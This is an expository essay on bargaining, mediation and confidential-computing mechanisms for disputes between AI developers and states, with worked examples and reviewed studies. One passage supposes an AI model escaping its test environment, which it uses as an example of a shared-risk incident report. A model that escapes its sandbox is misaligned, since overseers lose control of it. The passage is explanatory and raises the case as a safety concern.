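The revelation principle lets us treat the mediator as a plan that turns honest reports into proposals, possibly with some randomness. Suppose that for one pair of reports it would propose an even split with probability 30% and a 60–40 split otherwise. In direct talks, each country openly announces its costs and a number between 0 and 1, at the same moment as the other. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is below 0.3, they choose the even split. For example, 0.62 and 0.85 add up to 1.47, which leaves 0.47, so they choose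 60–40. As long as one country picks its number at random, the other cannot change the odds. If either country departs from the plan, both reject the settlement and fight.

Speaking openly does no harm here because each country's payoff from war depends only on its own cost. A country that preferred a settlement to war before hearing its opponent's cost still prefers it afterwards. Neither country has more reason to lie than it had with the mediator, because the same reports lead to the same settlements.

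The proof has two practical weaknesses. Parties who distrust each other may find it hard to exchange numbers simultaneously, a problem cryptographers also face. They must also be willing to fight over any departure from the plan, even if both would prefer the new terms to war. Fighting is technically an equilibrium, since neither side can keep the peace alone once the other has rejected the settlement, but real negotiators would probably renegotiate. The theorem shows that direct talks could match mediation, but it is less convincing as a prediction that they would.

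In the example, the countries can keep the peace without revealing anything. If a rule fixed their shares at 0.4 and 0.6, matching their chances of victory, each would prefer its share to war, whichever cost it had. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that such a rule exists whenever the parties know the odds and only their costs are secret. They also show that if costs can be as low as zero, any procedure that guarantees peace must give a country the same share on average whatever its cost, so a country can profit from its resolve only if there is some risk of war.

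Two AI developers that knew each other's capabilities, but not how badly a delay would hurt the other, could therefore divide an allowance of computing power by a formula based on those capabilities. But it would be difficult to get both to accept the formula. In the example, country 1 expects 0.6 if it can make its own demand, so it would not accept a guaranteed 0.4 instead.

### Does the record of past disputes agree?

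Fey and Ramsay tested their theorem on a database of 688 international crises that began between 1937 and the mid-1980s. William Dixon had earlier found that mediation made peaceful settlements more likely, but he counted as mediators arbitrators with binding powers and third parties that brought about negotiations, as well as simple go-betweens. Fey and Ramsay separated out the go-betweens who acted before any outside fact-finding, reasoning that these mediators probably had little knowledge of their own.

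The database divides each crisis into phases according to the danger of fighting. Fey and Ramsay compared phases of the same dispute with and without each kind of intervention, so that lasting differences between disputes could not distort the result. This left 1,008 phases to analyze. The outcome they measured was whether the dispute ended.

| Third party's role | Estimated effect (standard error) | Implied odds that the dispute ends |
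|---|---|---|
| Go-between before any fact-finding | 0.39 (0.46) | × 1.5 |
| Arbitrating or bringing about negotiations | 0.68 (0.33) | × 2.0 |
| Helping the parties to talk directly | 1.05 (0.39) | × 2.9 |

The first effect is not statistically significant and the other two are, which fits the theorem. But the margin of error for go-betweens runs from a 40% fall in the odds to more than a threefold rise, so the data cannot show that go-betweens add nothing, or even that they do less than arbitrators. The analysis also does not separate disputes over resolve from disputes over military strength, and the theorem applies only to disputes over resolve.

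Burcu Savun's work, which Fey and Ramsay cite as stronger support, compares mediators by how much they probably knew, measured by their embassies in the disputing countries and their trade and alliances with them. The predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no such links and 39.7% for those with the most. However, mediators with more links also have more influence over the parties, so knowledge may not be the reason they succeed.

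Fey and Ramsay also cite an experiment in which 212 students at the University of Maryland played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Only mediators who could offer aid or impose sanctions improved the students' payoffs. But agreement was more likely with a mediator who only relayed messages than with no mediator, which the theorem does not predict.

The theorem no longer applies if the mediator has its own information. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates met the leaders of both countries and shared findings from American intelligence and war games. According to a historical account that Fey and Ramsay quote, he told them that "war would be to neither side's advantage". Fey and Ramsay believe that this reduced each side's uncertainty enough to make an agreement possible. But this is a single case, and the leaders may have heeded a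 warning from the United States for other reasons.

An AI mediator could imitate Gates by testing both developers' models itself, or by using satellite images to estimate how many chips a state is running. Fey and Ramsay accept that outsiders can sometimes discover such facts. But a mediator can learn about a leader's resolve or a hidden political constraint only from the leader. Fey and Ramsay also quote Kyle Beardsley's observation that few intermediaries have better intelligence than the disputants and are willing to share it.

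An informed mediator also doesn't necessarily protect the party with the secret. If the mediator truthfully told country 1 what war would cost country 2, country 1 would demand 0.9 from a high-cost opponent and 0.5 from a low-cost one. There would be no war, but country 2 would get the same payoff as without the mediator. Country 1 would get the entire gain from peace, raising its average payoff from 0.6 to 0.7.

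In the working-paper version of the article, Fey and Ramsay extend the argument to international institutions that rely on reports they cannot check, such as governments' assessments of their own treaty compliance. An AI treaty body that only collected declarations would have the same weakness. It could still be useful in other ways, such as giving governments political cover for talks. Fey and Ramsay note that Norway did this for the Israeli government, which held secret talks with the Palestinians when many Israelis opposed direct negotiation.

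### When the secret is strength

Hörner and colleagues explain in a footnote that their mediator does better than direct talks because the parties in their model hide their strength, an interdependent value that affects both sides' payoffs. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the parties hide their costs of war, a private value that affects only their own payoffs.

Suppose that in the open lottery from the previous section's worked case, a strong party and a weak one announce their strength openly, and the draw selects an even split. The strong party now knows its opponent is weak, so it refuses 0.5 and fights for 0.7. It would have accepted the same split from a confidential mediator, because it would not have known whether its opponent was strong or weak.

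A strong party accepts some settlements only while it is unsure what war is worth to it, and open talks remove that uncertainty. This can't happen with private values, because each party knows its own losses from war and so already knows what war is worth to it.

Whether a confidential mediator can improve on direct talks between AI rivals thus depends partly on what they are hiding.

| Secret | Whose payoff from a conflict it changes | Whether an outsider can discover it |
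|---|---|---|
| Sales that a developer would lose during a pause | Its own | Only roughly |
| How much loss a government would accept to win a race | Its own | Hardly at all |
| How well a hidden model can attack computer systems | Both sides' | By testing the model |
| How many chips a state could use in a race | Both sides' | Partly, by inspection |
| Whether a training method that both sides use is dangerous | Both sides' | By repeating the tests |

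Fey and Ramsay compare facts like the last one to the amount of oil under a disputed territory. An incident report can contain such facts. If a model escaped its test environment because of a technique that every developer uses, the other developers learn from the report about their own models as well as about the developer that had the accident.

The division is not always clear. A developer that would lose a lot from a pause may be about to release an unusually strong model, so admitting the cost can also reveal its strength. Costs unrelated to a developer's progress, such as interest on its debts, are closer to true private values. A designer therefore cannot assume that a question about the cost of delay is harmless just because it does not mention capabilities.

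### Two developers bargain over a delay

Even when each party's secret is only what the deal is worth to itself, and the parties can pay each other, some worthwhile deals will fail. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for one seller and one buyer of a single object. The proof assumes that each trader knows what the object is worth to it and treats the other's value as an independent draw from a known range. Every value within each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. Both traders are risk-neutral, nobody else contributes money, and either can stay out after learning its own value.

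Under these conditions, no procedure can simultaneously make honesty each trader's best policy, ensure that neither expects to lose by taking part, and transfer the object if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does.

This is because a buyer can understate what the object is worth to it, and a seller can overstate it, so each must profit at least as much from honesty as it could from lying. Suppose that both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6. But the buyer and the seller would each need an average profit of at least 1/6 to stay honest. Someone else would have to supply the missing 1/6, which is as much as the trade creates.

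Without this subsidy, the best procedure allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. For positive values of the difference *d* between the buyer's value and the seller's, the probability density is 1 − *d*. The average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the 1/6 that would be gained if every beneficial trade happened.

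A simple game can achieve this result. The seller and the buyer each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Neither writes down its true value. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value *v* asks for ⅔*v* + ¼, and a buyer with value *v* offers ⅔*v* + 1/12. They therefore trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result means that neither a longer negotiation nor a cleverer mediator could increase the average gain.

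The theorem applies directly to the delay in the previous section if each developer already knows its own figure, which could be anything from $0 to $100 million. If the delay would cost the releasing developer $40 million and be worth $60 million to the partner, the releasing developer asks for $51.7 million and the partner offers $48.3 million. The talks fail, although a deal would have left the two developers $20 million better off in total.

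On average, the best procedure produces a gain of $14.1 million out of a possible $16.7 million. It misses about 44% of the deals that would have benefited both developers, but these are the ones worth least to them. Everyone else may lose more from these missed deals than the developers do, because neither developer's figure includes any benefit to the public from having more time to prepare for a dangerous model.

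A cruder rule does almost as well without requiring either developer to report its figure. If the price of a delay were fixed at $50 million and either developer could say no, they would agree whenever the cost was below $50 million and the value above it. The average gain would be $12.5 million, three quarters of the maximum. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that the loss from private information is at most half of the possible gain when the median cost to the seller is below the median value to the buyer. Each developer's answer still reveals whether its figure is above or below $50 million, but this is much less than an exact report would reveal.

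The most direct way to overcome the theorem's limit is for a third party to pay. A government that wanted the delay for the public's sake could cover the shortfall, which in this example would average $16.7 million per negotiation. It would also have to pay developers that would have agreed anyway, because it could not tell which ones they were.

A designer could also change when the developers commit. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that an earlier mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet achieves every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but some traders who already know their values would expect to lose by taking part. Developers might therefore sign up before they start training a model, while none of them knows what a delay would cost. Some would later regret signing, so the agreement would need a court or regulator that could hold them to it. Companies in the same country may have such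 an authority, but rival states usually don't.

The theorem also requires that the figures can fall anywhere within their ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. A delay might resemble this example if its cost depended almost entirely on whether the developer would miss one large contract. But having only a few possible values doesn't guarantee perfect efficiency, as the example from Myerson's Nobel lecture showed, and even a small chance of values in between makes it impossible again.

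*Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites several proofs that trade becomes almost fully efficient with many buyers and sellers, but this exception is little help when only a handful of developers can build the most capable models.

In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) extended the theorem and found that, for uniformly distributed gains and losses, the most efficient mechanism favours the status quo. In the example, the releasing developer is free to go ahead unless someone pays it to wait, so failed talks lead to too few delays. If it needed its rival's consent, failed talks would lead to too many delays. A regulator that considered a premature release much worse than an unnecessary delay might prefer to require consent, though rivals could abuse their veto.

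All these calculations concern a single negotiation. A developer that expects to bargain again has another reason to hide its figure, because its partner could use an honest answer against it next time.

### When no procedure can guarantee peace

The limits are stricter when the parties hide their strength. Fey and Ramsay (2011) ask whether any bargaining procedure could rule out war if each side can reject a settlement and fight. They assume that both countries know the costs of war and that each country's strength is independent of the other's.

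In a simple example, two states dispute an allowance of computing power worth 1, which they can divide by treaty or race to win. Each is strong or weak with equal probability. A strong state always beats a weak one, and equally matched states each have an even chance. Fey and Ramsay use a continuous range of strengths, but the logic is the same. A strong state wins 75% of the time. If the race costs each state 0.1, a strong state expects 0.65 from racing, so it will not accept a treaty that gives it less on average.

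A weak state must also get 0.65. If the treaty always prevents a race, a state's share depends only on what it reports, not its true strength. If reporting strength earned a larger share, every weak state would claim to be strong. Weak and strong states alike must therefore receive the same average share, and it must be large enough for the strongest. But two states cannot both receive 0.65 of a prize worth 1.

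In general, let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the chance of winning that state 1 would expect if it were its strongest possible type, averaged over its possible opponents, and define *s*<sub>2</sub> the same way for state 2. No procedure can guarantee peace if the states' costs satisfy *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> < *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> − 1. In the example, the costs add up to 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.5, so the condition holds. If the race cost each state 0.25 instead, the total cost would equal the right-hand side, and both states would accept an even split without revealing anything.

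This means that a mediator cannot abolish the risk of conflict when conflict is cheap, though it may still reduce the risk.

Two states that don't know each other's strength could still accept an even split if both came to believe that an AI race would do each of them great damage. Gates made this kind of argument to India and Pakistan. To encourage that belief, the states would disclose evidence of a shared danger, which each may find easier to publish than evidence of its own lead.

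A third party could also add to the prize the states are dividing. Fey and Ramsay show that a subsidy equal to the shortfall is enough, which in the example is 30% of the original prize. When war costs little, the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

Penalties don't work as well as subsidies. A mediator could try to discourage false claims of strength by destroying part of the prize whenever a party made one. Fey and Ramsay (2009) prove in *Mechanism design goes to war* that this cannot guarantee peace where a settlement that divided the whole prize could not. A party would still need the same average share whether it was weak or strong, and less would be left to satisfy the strongest.

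Their 2009 article also considers correlated secrets, where a country that expects a lot from war is likely to face one that expects little. They assume that the two countries' expected payoffs from war add up to less than 1 and that all such pairs of payoffs are equally likely. In this case too, no procedure can guarantee peace as long as both countries can fight after seeing the proposed settlement.

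If countries can refuse only before the talks begin, a powerful third party can guarantee peace. It asks each country what it expects to get from war, as a share of a prize worth 1. If the two claims add up to less than 1, each country gets what it claimed. If they add up to 1 or more, at least one country must have exaggerated, and the third party leaves each with its claim minus 1. Suppose a country expects 0.4 but claims 0.6, while its opponent reports honestly and is equally likely to expect anything between 0 and 0.6. The claims are compatible two times out of three, and the country gets 0.6. Otherwise it gets −0.4. Its average is about 0.27, less than the 0.4 it would have received by being honest.

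The third party must be able to punish both countries, including one that told the truth. It need not be neutral, and could even keep the whole benefit of peace for itself. A national government might be able to punish two companies in its territory, but it is hard to see who could punish both the United States and China.

In the earlier case of independent strengths, the impossibility remains even if the parties lose the right to leave at the end and must accept whatever the procedure proposes, because the proof uses only what the strongest type expects on average before it sees a settlement. To avoid this result, a designer would also need to take away their right to refuse at the start. Fey and Ramsay (2011) mention another exception, in which war occurs only if both sides choose it. This exception doesn't apply to an AI race, because one developer can start racing without the others'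 consent.

### What a refusal tells the others

The participation constraint is simple to check if the payoff from staying out is fixed. But if one developer refuses to join a disclosure scheme, the others may draw conclusions from the refusal and treat that developer differently. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) includes these conclusions in the constraint. In the published version (1995), the parties first vote on whether to adopt the mechanism. If anyone objects, they play the original game with new beliefs about whoever objected.

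This can make a party less willing to join. In the worked case of mediation, a strong party expects 0.525 whether it joins or fights, so it just satisfies the ordinary constraint. But if it refuses and its opponent takes the refusal as a sign of strength, a weak opponent might concede 0.7 without a fight, and a strong one might settle for an even split. The refusing party would then get 0.6 on average, so it would rather stay out.

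But a weak party could also get 0.6 by refusing, more than the 0.4375 it expects from mediation. If weak parties refused too, their opponents would be wrong to treat a refusal as a sign of strength. Cramton and Palfrey therefore require opponents' beliefs about who refused to be consistent with who would gain by refusing. They call a mechanism *ratifiable* if it passes this test, and find that the test can be stricter or looser than the ordinary participation constraint.

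Developers are more willing to join a disclosure scheme when refusing looks bad. Suppose a regulator invites developers to report accidents in confidence, and everyone assumes that a company that stays out has had one. A developer that expects to lose a little by taking part may join anyway to avoid suspicion. The scheme's designer can increase this pressure by publishing the names of those who refuse, or reduce it by keeping them secret. Publishing the names may bring in more developers, but it would also harm a developer that had no accident to hide and stayed out only to protect a training method.

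## The case for secure computation and conditional release

A mediator can leak what it hears in confidence, as *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) illustrates with a story about the poet Goethe. Goethe wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his poems, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. If the offer met the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum, so the publisher had no reason to offer less than the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer told the publisher the minimum, and the publisher could then offer exactly that much.

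Supporters of secure computation would replace the go-between with a procedure that both sides can check. Some procedures reveal only the answer to a question the parties agreed on in advance, such as whether a model has passed a test. Others release the whole secret only once the recipient is bound to pay for it or to act as promised.

### Proving that a warhead is real

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Most such proofs are calculations, but Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston designed a physical one in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors would have to confirm that the objects a country hands over for dismantling are real warheads, but the country cannot let them look inside because the design is secret.

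The inspectors start with a warhead they can assume is real, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. They then compare each object with it:

1. The inspectors send neutrons through the object onto a grid of detectors. Some parts block more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form an image of the design.
2. To prevent this, the country secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that image. Suppose a real warhead adds 300 counts at one detector, and both sides have agreed on a total of 1,000. The country starts that detector at 700.
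3. The inspectors read the totals. A real warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, which gives a blank image. A dummy that let through 450 neutrons at that point would bring the total to 1,150.
4. The country could cheat by starting the detector at 550 to suit the dummy. It therefore has to supply two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the trusted warhead and which behind the other object. A set made for the dummy has an even chance of ending up behind the trusted warhead, where it would show 850.

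After five rounds with fresh detectors, a dummy has only a 1 in 32 chance of escaping notice.

Neutron counts vary by chance, and that variation could reveal information. The starting counts therefore vary randomly in the same way, so that the noise in the totals looks alike at every detector. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and they have no electronics for either side to rig. An honest country reveals nothing about its design, but one that submits a dummy reveals how it differs from a real warhead, which further discourages cheating.

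Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea only in computer simulations. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston built a laboratory version and used it to distinguish arrangements of metal cubes. That experiment was still far from inspecting warheads under a treaty.

An AI developer could publish a short digital fingerprint of its model's weights. It could then prove by calculation, without showing the weights, that a model with this fingerprint scored below some threshold on a test. The developer could not switch to a different model later, because the new weights would not match the fingerprint.

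### Bargaining under a hidden rule

Canetti and colleagues apply zero-knowledge proofs to the rules of a negotiation. Economists usually assume that whoever designs a mechanism has to publish it, because participants could not otherwise check that honesty is in their interest or that the designer follows the rules. But publishing the rules can reveal the designer's secrets. If a developer offers to postpone a release for $50 million, a rival may be able to work out how much the delay would cost the developer.

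Under their procedure, the developer instead sends the rival a scrambled version of its rule, with a proof that the rule never makes the rival worse off and never rewards it for lying. The developer can't change the rule after sending this message. The rival then names the most it would pay, say $40 million. The developer answers "no deal" and proves that the hidden rule requires this answer. The rival learns only that the price was above $40 million, which is all a discreet mediator would have told it.

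The guarantee is strong but not absolute. If two possible rules fit everything the rival has seen, its chance of guessing which one is in use is at most ½ + *ε*, where *ε* is a tiny number chosen in advance. The chance of catching a developer that breaks its own rule is at least 1 − *ε*. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers, are as hard as most experts believe, and that neither side has vastly more computing power than expected. Canetti and colleagues point out that secure websites rely on the same kind of assumption.

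This procedure protects only the party that designs the rule. The rival still has to tell the developer how much it values a delay, and would need another method to keep that figure secret.

### Comparing two developers' capabilities

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Suppose two developers have agreed to hold safety talks once either has a model that scores above a danger threshold on a common test. Each knows whether its own model has crossed the threshold, but neither wants to disclose this. To find out whether the talks should begin, they can use a method that the computer scientist Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s.

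Developer A makes four keys, which stand for "A has crossed", "A has not", "B has crossed" and "B has not". It also prepares four boxes, one for each combination of answers, and each box opens only with the two matching keys. A puts a slip marked "no" in the box for neither having crossed and a slip marked "yes" in each of the other three. It shuffles the boxes and sends them to developer B, together with the key for its own true answer. The keys carry no labels, so B cannot tell which answer A's key stands for.

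B now needs the key for its own answer, but asking for it openly would reveal that answer to A. The two developers therefore use *oblivious transfer*, an exchange in which the sender offers two items, the receiver obtains exactly one, and the sender cannot tell which. B's two keys open a single box. B reads the slip inside and tells A the result. In practice the boxes and keys are encrypted numbers, and a longer calculation needs many of them.

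The method hides everything except the answer, but the answer can reveal a lot when only two developers take part. If the answer is "yes", a developer that has not crossed the threshold learns that the other has, while a developer that has crossed it learns nothing about the other. The leader therefore gets no protection from a rival that is behind, which is probably the protection it wanted most. The method works better in a larger group. With five developers, one that had not crossed the threshold would learn only that at least one of the other four had.

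The parties also have to limit how many comparisons they run. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, seven comparisons with different thresholds are enough to find the higher of the two scores exactly.

### Testing a model without revealing the test

In the example, each developer reports its own test result. An outside evaluator could run the test instead, but then the evaluator and the developer would each need information that the other wants to keep private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem".

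A developer wants to protect its model's weights, design, training methods and safeguards. The evaluator wants to protect its questions, because a model trained on them would get a misleadingly high score. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be too dangerous to share. The scoring method may need protection too, since a developer could use it to train a model to score well without making the model any safer.

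When OpenAI's o3 model appeared, outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's own systems, where the company could have recorded the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why o3 was tested on the semi-private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, rather than the fully private one. They find that proposals for outside testing usually consider the developer's privacy but rarely the evaluator's.

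Purely mathematical protection is still very slow. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) used secure multi-party computation to run a language model with 7 billion weights, taking about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). At that speed, a 1,000-word answer would take four or five days. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) could prove in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion weights had calculated its output correctly. The most capable models are much larger, and a test of dangerous capabilities may require them to run for hours.

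A *trusted execution environment* is much faster. This is a sealed part of a processor that hides data from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running (*attestation*). *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements showing a slowdown of at most 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips. After both parties checked the attestation, the developer would send its encrypted model to the sealed hardware and the evaluator would send its encrypted questions. The hardware would run the test, release the agreed score and delete the rest. It could also attach a fingerprint of the tested model to the score, so that the developer could not submit a safe version for testing and sell a different one.

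OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested this arrangement with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used a small public model and harmless questions in place of real ones, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a frontier model running on many chips at once.

Even if the engineering works, the evaluator loses some ability to investigate. An experienced tester reads a model's answers, notices something odd and tries a new question. Bucknall and colleagues list many things such a tester might need, including a version of the model without safeguards, its internal calculations and its training data. A program that outputs a single score is good for confirming that a model passed a known test, but much less useful for finding dangers nobody thought to test for.

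### Releasing the secret once both sides agree

Sometimes the recipient needs the secret itself. A developer that wants to buy a safer training technique has to judge the whole technique, because a few proven facts about it may mislead. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who asks for proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. Proving a fact can also reveal valuable information. During the Second World War, news that the United States had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have saved rival programmes from spending time on methods that could not work.

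"NDAI Agreements" proposes to solve Arrow's paradox by having a computer program inspect everything on the buyer's behalf and delete what it learned if there is no deal, which a human representative couldn't do. The title combines "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) with "AI".

In their model, an inventor has a secret whose value only the inventor knows. Suppose the secret would be worth $100 million with a buyer's investment and $40 million if the inventor developed it alone. Without protection against copying, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps $40 million, the buyer gets nothing, and they lose the chance to share another $60 million.

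With sealed hardware, the deal works as follows:

1. The inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into the hardware. The inventor's agent carries the secret, and the buyer's agent carries a budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, which judges what it is worth.
3. The agents bargain over a price, and each can accept or leave.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either leaves, it deletes everything.

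If the agents split the extra $60 million equally, the inventor receives $70 million and the buyer keeps $30 million. The inventor has no reason to withhold anything, because the price rises with the value of what the inventor's agent reveals, and the buyer can't take it without paying.

The hardware may still fail. Stephenson and colleagues therefore propose splitting the secret among several companies that run such hardware, so that no fewer than *k* of them acting together could reassemble it. Suppose that each conspirator has a probability *p* of exposing the theft, that the conspirators would share a secret worth *V*, and that each would pay a penalty *C* if caught. They all escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Theft does not pay as long as the gain that each can expect, (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>*V*/*k*, is no more than the expected penalty, (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)*C*.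 The most valuable secret that the arrangement can fully protect is therefore

*V*<sub>max</sub> = *kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If the secret is worth more than *V*<sub>max</sub> and can be divided, the inventor reveals only a part worth that much. Both sides still do better than with no disclosure.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate the limit for five companies, any three of which could reassemble the secret. They assume that a company would lose its whole confidential-computing business if caught, and value that business at $7.5 billion per company. With *p* at 0.5%, three independent breaches would have a 1.5% chance of discovery, which gives a limit of about $340 million. But they assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect, so they use 4.4% instead, which raises the limit to about $1 billion.

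They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the model fits companies better than governments. A training method that put one developer ahead of all the others could easily be worth more than a billion dollars. The penalty also depends on customers and courts. If a government ordered its own cloud companies to hand over a rival's secret, it could protect them from legal punishment and compensate them for lost business, so *C* might be close to zero. Spreading the secret across companies in several countries would help, but not if the companies all used chips from a manufacturer that one government could pressure.

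The agents can also make mistakes. Suppose secrets are worth up to $100 million, the inventor should get 60% of the value, and the buyer's agent aims for exactly that price but misses it by a random amount in either direction. The inventor's agent refuses any offer that is too low, so half of all deals fail, even if the errors are small. In the other half, the buyer overpays. In this example, the buyer still gains on average if the errors stay below $40 million. If a budget stops the agent from paying more than $60 million, the buyer can tolerate errors of up to $60 million. A buyer can therefore use an unreliable agent without losing money on average, although many good deals will fall through.

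Schlegel and Sun argue that the ability to forget would also help in ordinary bargaining. If sealed agents handled each negotiation and kept no record of rejected offers, a developer that expected to bargain with the same partner again would have less reason to hide how much a delay would hurt it. The partner would still remember completed deals.

### Would AI agents actually disclose?

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether language models disclose more when they have evidence that they are running inside sealed hardware. They had earlier tried the idea in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate in secret. They expected confidential talks to produce more alliances, but the AI players sent fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances. They suspected that the models had not understood or believed that the talks were safe.

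In the new test, ten models each played an inventor's agent. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of an invention, and the model had to decide what to reveal. Its instructions explained *NDAI Agreements* and told it to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. Bottazzi and Park told the models that they were either outside or inside sealed hardware. In two other versions, the models also had to use a tool to check the attestation, and the check either succeeded or failed. Each model ran each version five times for each of ten inventions, for 2,000 runs in all. Another language model then estimated what share of the secret details each reply revealed.

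| Model | Told it is not in sealed hardware | Told it is in sealed hardware | Told it is, and check succeeds | Told it is, but check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 64% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 31% | 53% | 79% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 57% | 16% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 89% | 93% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 75% | 22% | 1% |
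| Grok 4 | 20% | 41% | 60% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 17% | 18% | 28% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32% | 44% | 36% | 11% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 15% | 23% | 45% | 1% |
| Average | 30% | 45% | 47% | 9% |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful check varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed nearly three times as much, while GPT-4o disclosed about 70% less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can recognise danger but can't reliably recognise safety.

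The drops after a successful check may have another cause, though. At least half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in that version revealed nothing. Having to use a tool may have changed how these models replied, whatever the result. The experiment had no version with an uninformative tool to rule this out.

None of the models was in sealed hardware. The researchers supplied all the evidence as text, and a dishonest host could supply the same text. But an agent might not need to judge its surroundings, because the inventor can check the attestation from outside before handing over the secret and then instruct the agent to disclose everything. The experiment did not test this instruction, which Stephenson and colleagues' model assumes the inventor would want to give.

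Some agents revealed too much, which is more worrying for a developer. GPT-5.2 disclosed 59% of the details when told that its messages might leak, and 44% after the security check failed. A developer that relied on such an agent could lose much of its secret before any deal, even if the hardware worked perfectly.

### Disclosing only to a party that has committed itself

An agreement between rivals often depends less on payment than on how each side will use the information disclosed. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of a country that could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point.

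We can adapt their example to two states in an AI dispute. State 2 would win a conflict with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 of the value in dispute, so a strong state 2 expects 0.6 from fighting and a weak one 0.3. State 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that state 2 is strong. State 1 does best by offering 0.3, which gives it an average of 0.55, compared with 0.4 if it offered 0.6. A strong state 2 refuses 0.3, and the two fight.

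Inspectors could confirm state 2's strength, but they would also find a security flaw in its data centres. State 1 would then offer 0.6 and exploit the flaw, which would leave state 2 worse off than fighting. State 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If state 1 first binds itself to offer a strong opponent 0.65 and not to exploit the flaw, state 2 can safely let the inspectors in. State 2 then gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and state 1 gets 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from fighting a strong opponent.

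*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) turns this into a general theory. Each party submits a *commitment device*, such as a computer program that acts for it. The device reads the other parties' devices, then determines whether to disclose its owner's private information to each of the other parties and what action to take. The action can also depend on what the others disclose and on a random signal that everyone can see.

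In the simplest arrangement, every party submits the same agreed device. If all the devices match, each discloses its owner's secret and carries out the agreed plan. If one party submits something else, the other devices disclose nothing to that party and take whatever action would hurt it most. They can share information among themselves to coordinate the punishment.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure for itself while the others were trying to punish it. These outcomes include efficient ones that no honest mechanism could reach under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. For example, the devices could make possible the previous section's failed deal, in which a delay would cost one developer $40 million and be worth $60 million to the other. If each figure is verifiable and each developer reveals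 it only to a partner already committed to a fair split, neither can lie and the deal goes ahead.

The result requires that disclosures be verifiable, that the devices bind their owners, and that each party be able to read the others' devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems can meet all these requirements, and present the theory as an ideal to work towards.

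The theorem also allows some unattractive agreements. In the example, state 1 expects 0.55 without any commitments. State 2 could use its device to threaten to fight unless state 1 agrees to give state 2 a share equal to state 2's chance of winning, 0.7 if strong and 0.4 if weak. State 1 would then expect 0.51, and it would accept because fighting would give it only 0.41 on average. The commitments prevent a conflict here, but they also let one side make threats that would not have been credible before. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes a similar finding by Kovarik and co-authors, that an ability to simulate other agents can make everyone worse off by enabling new threats.

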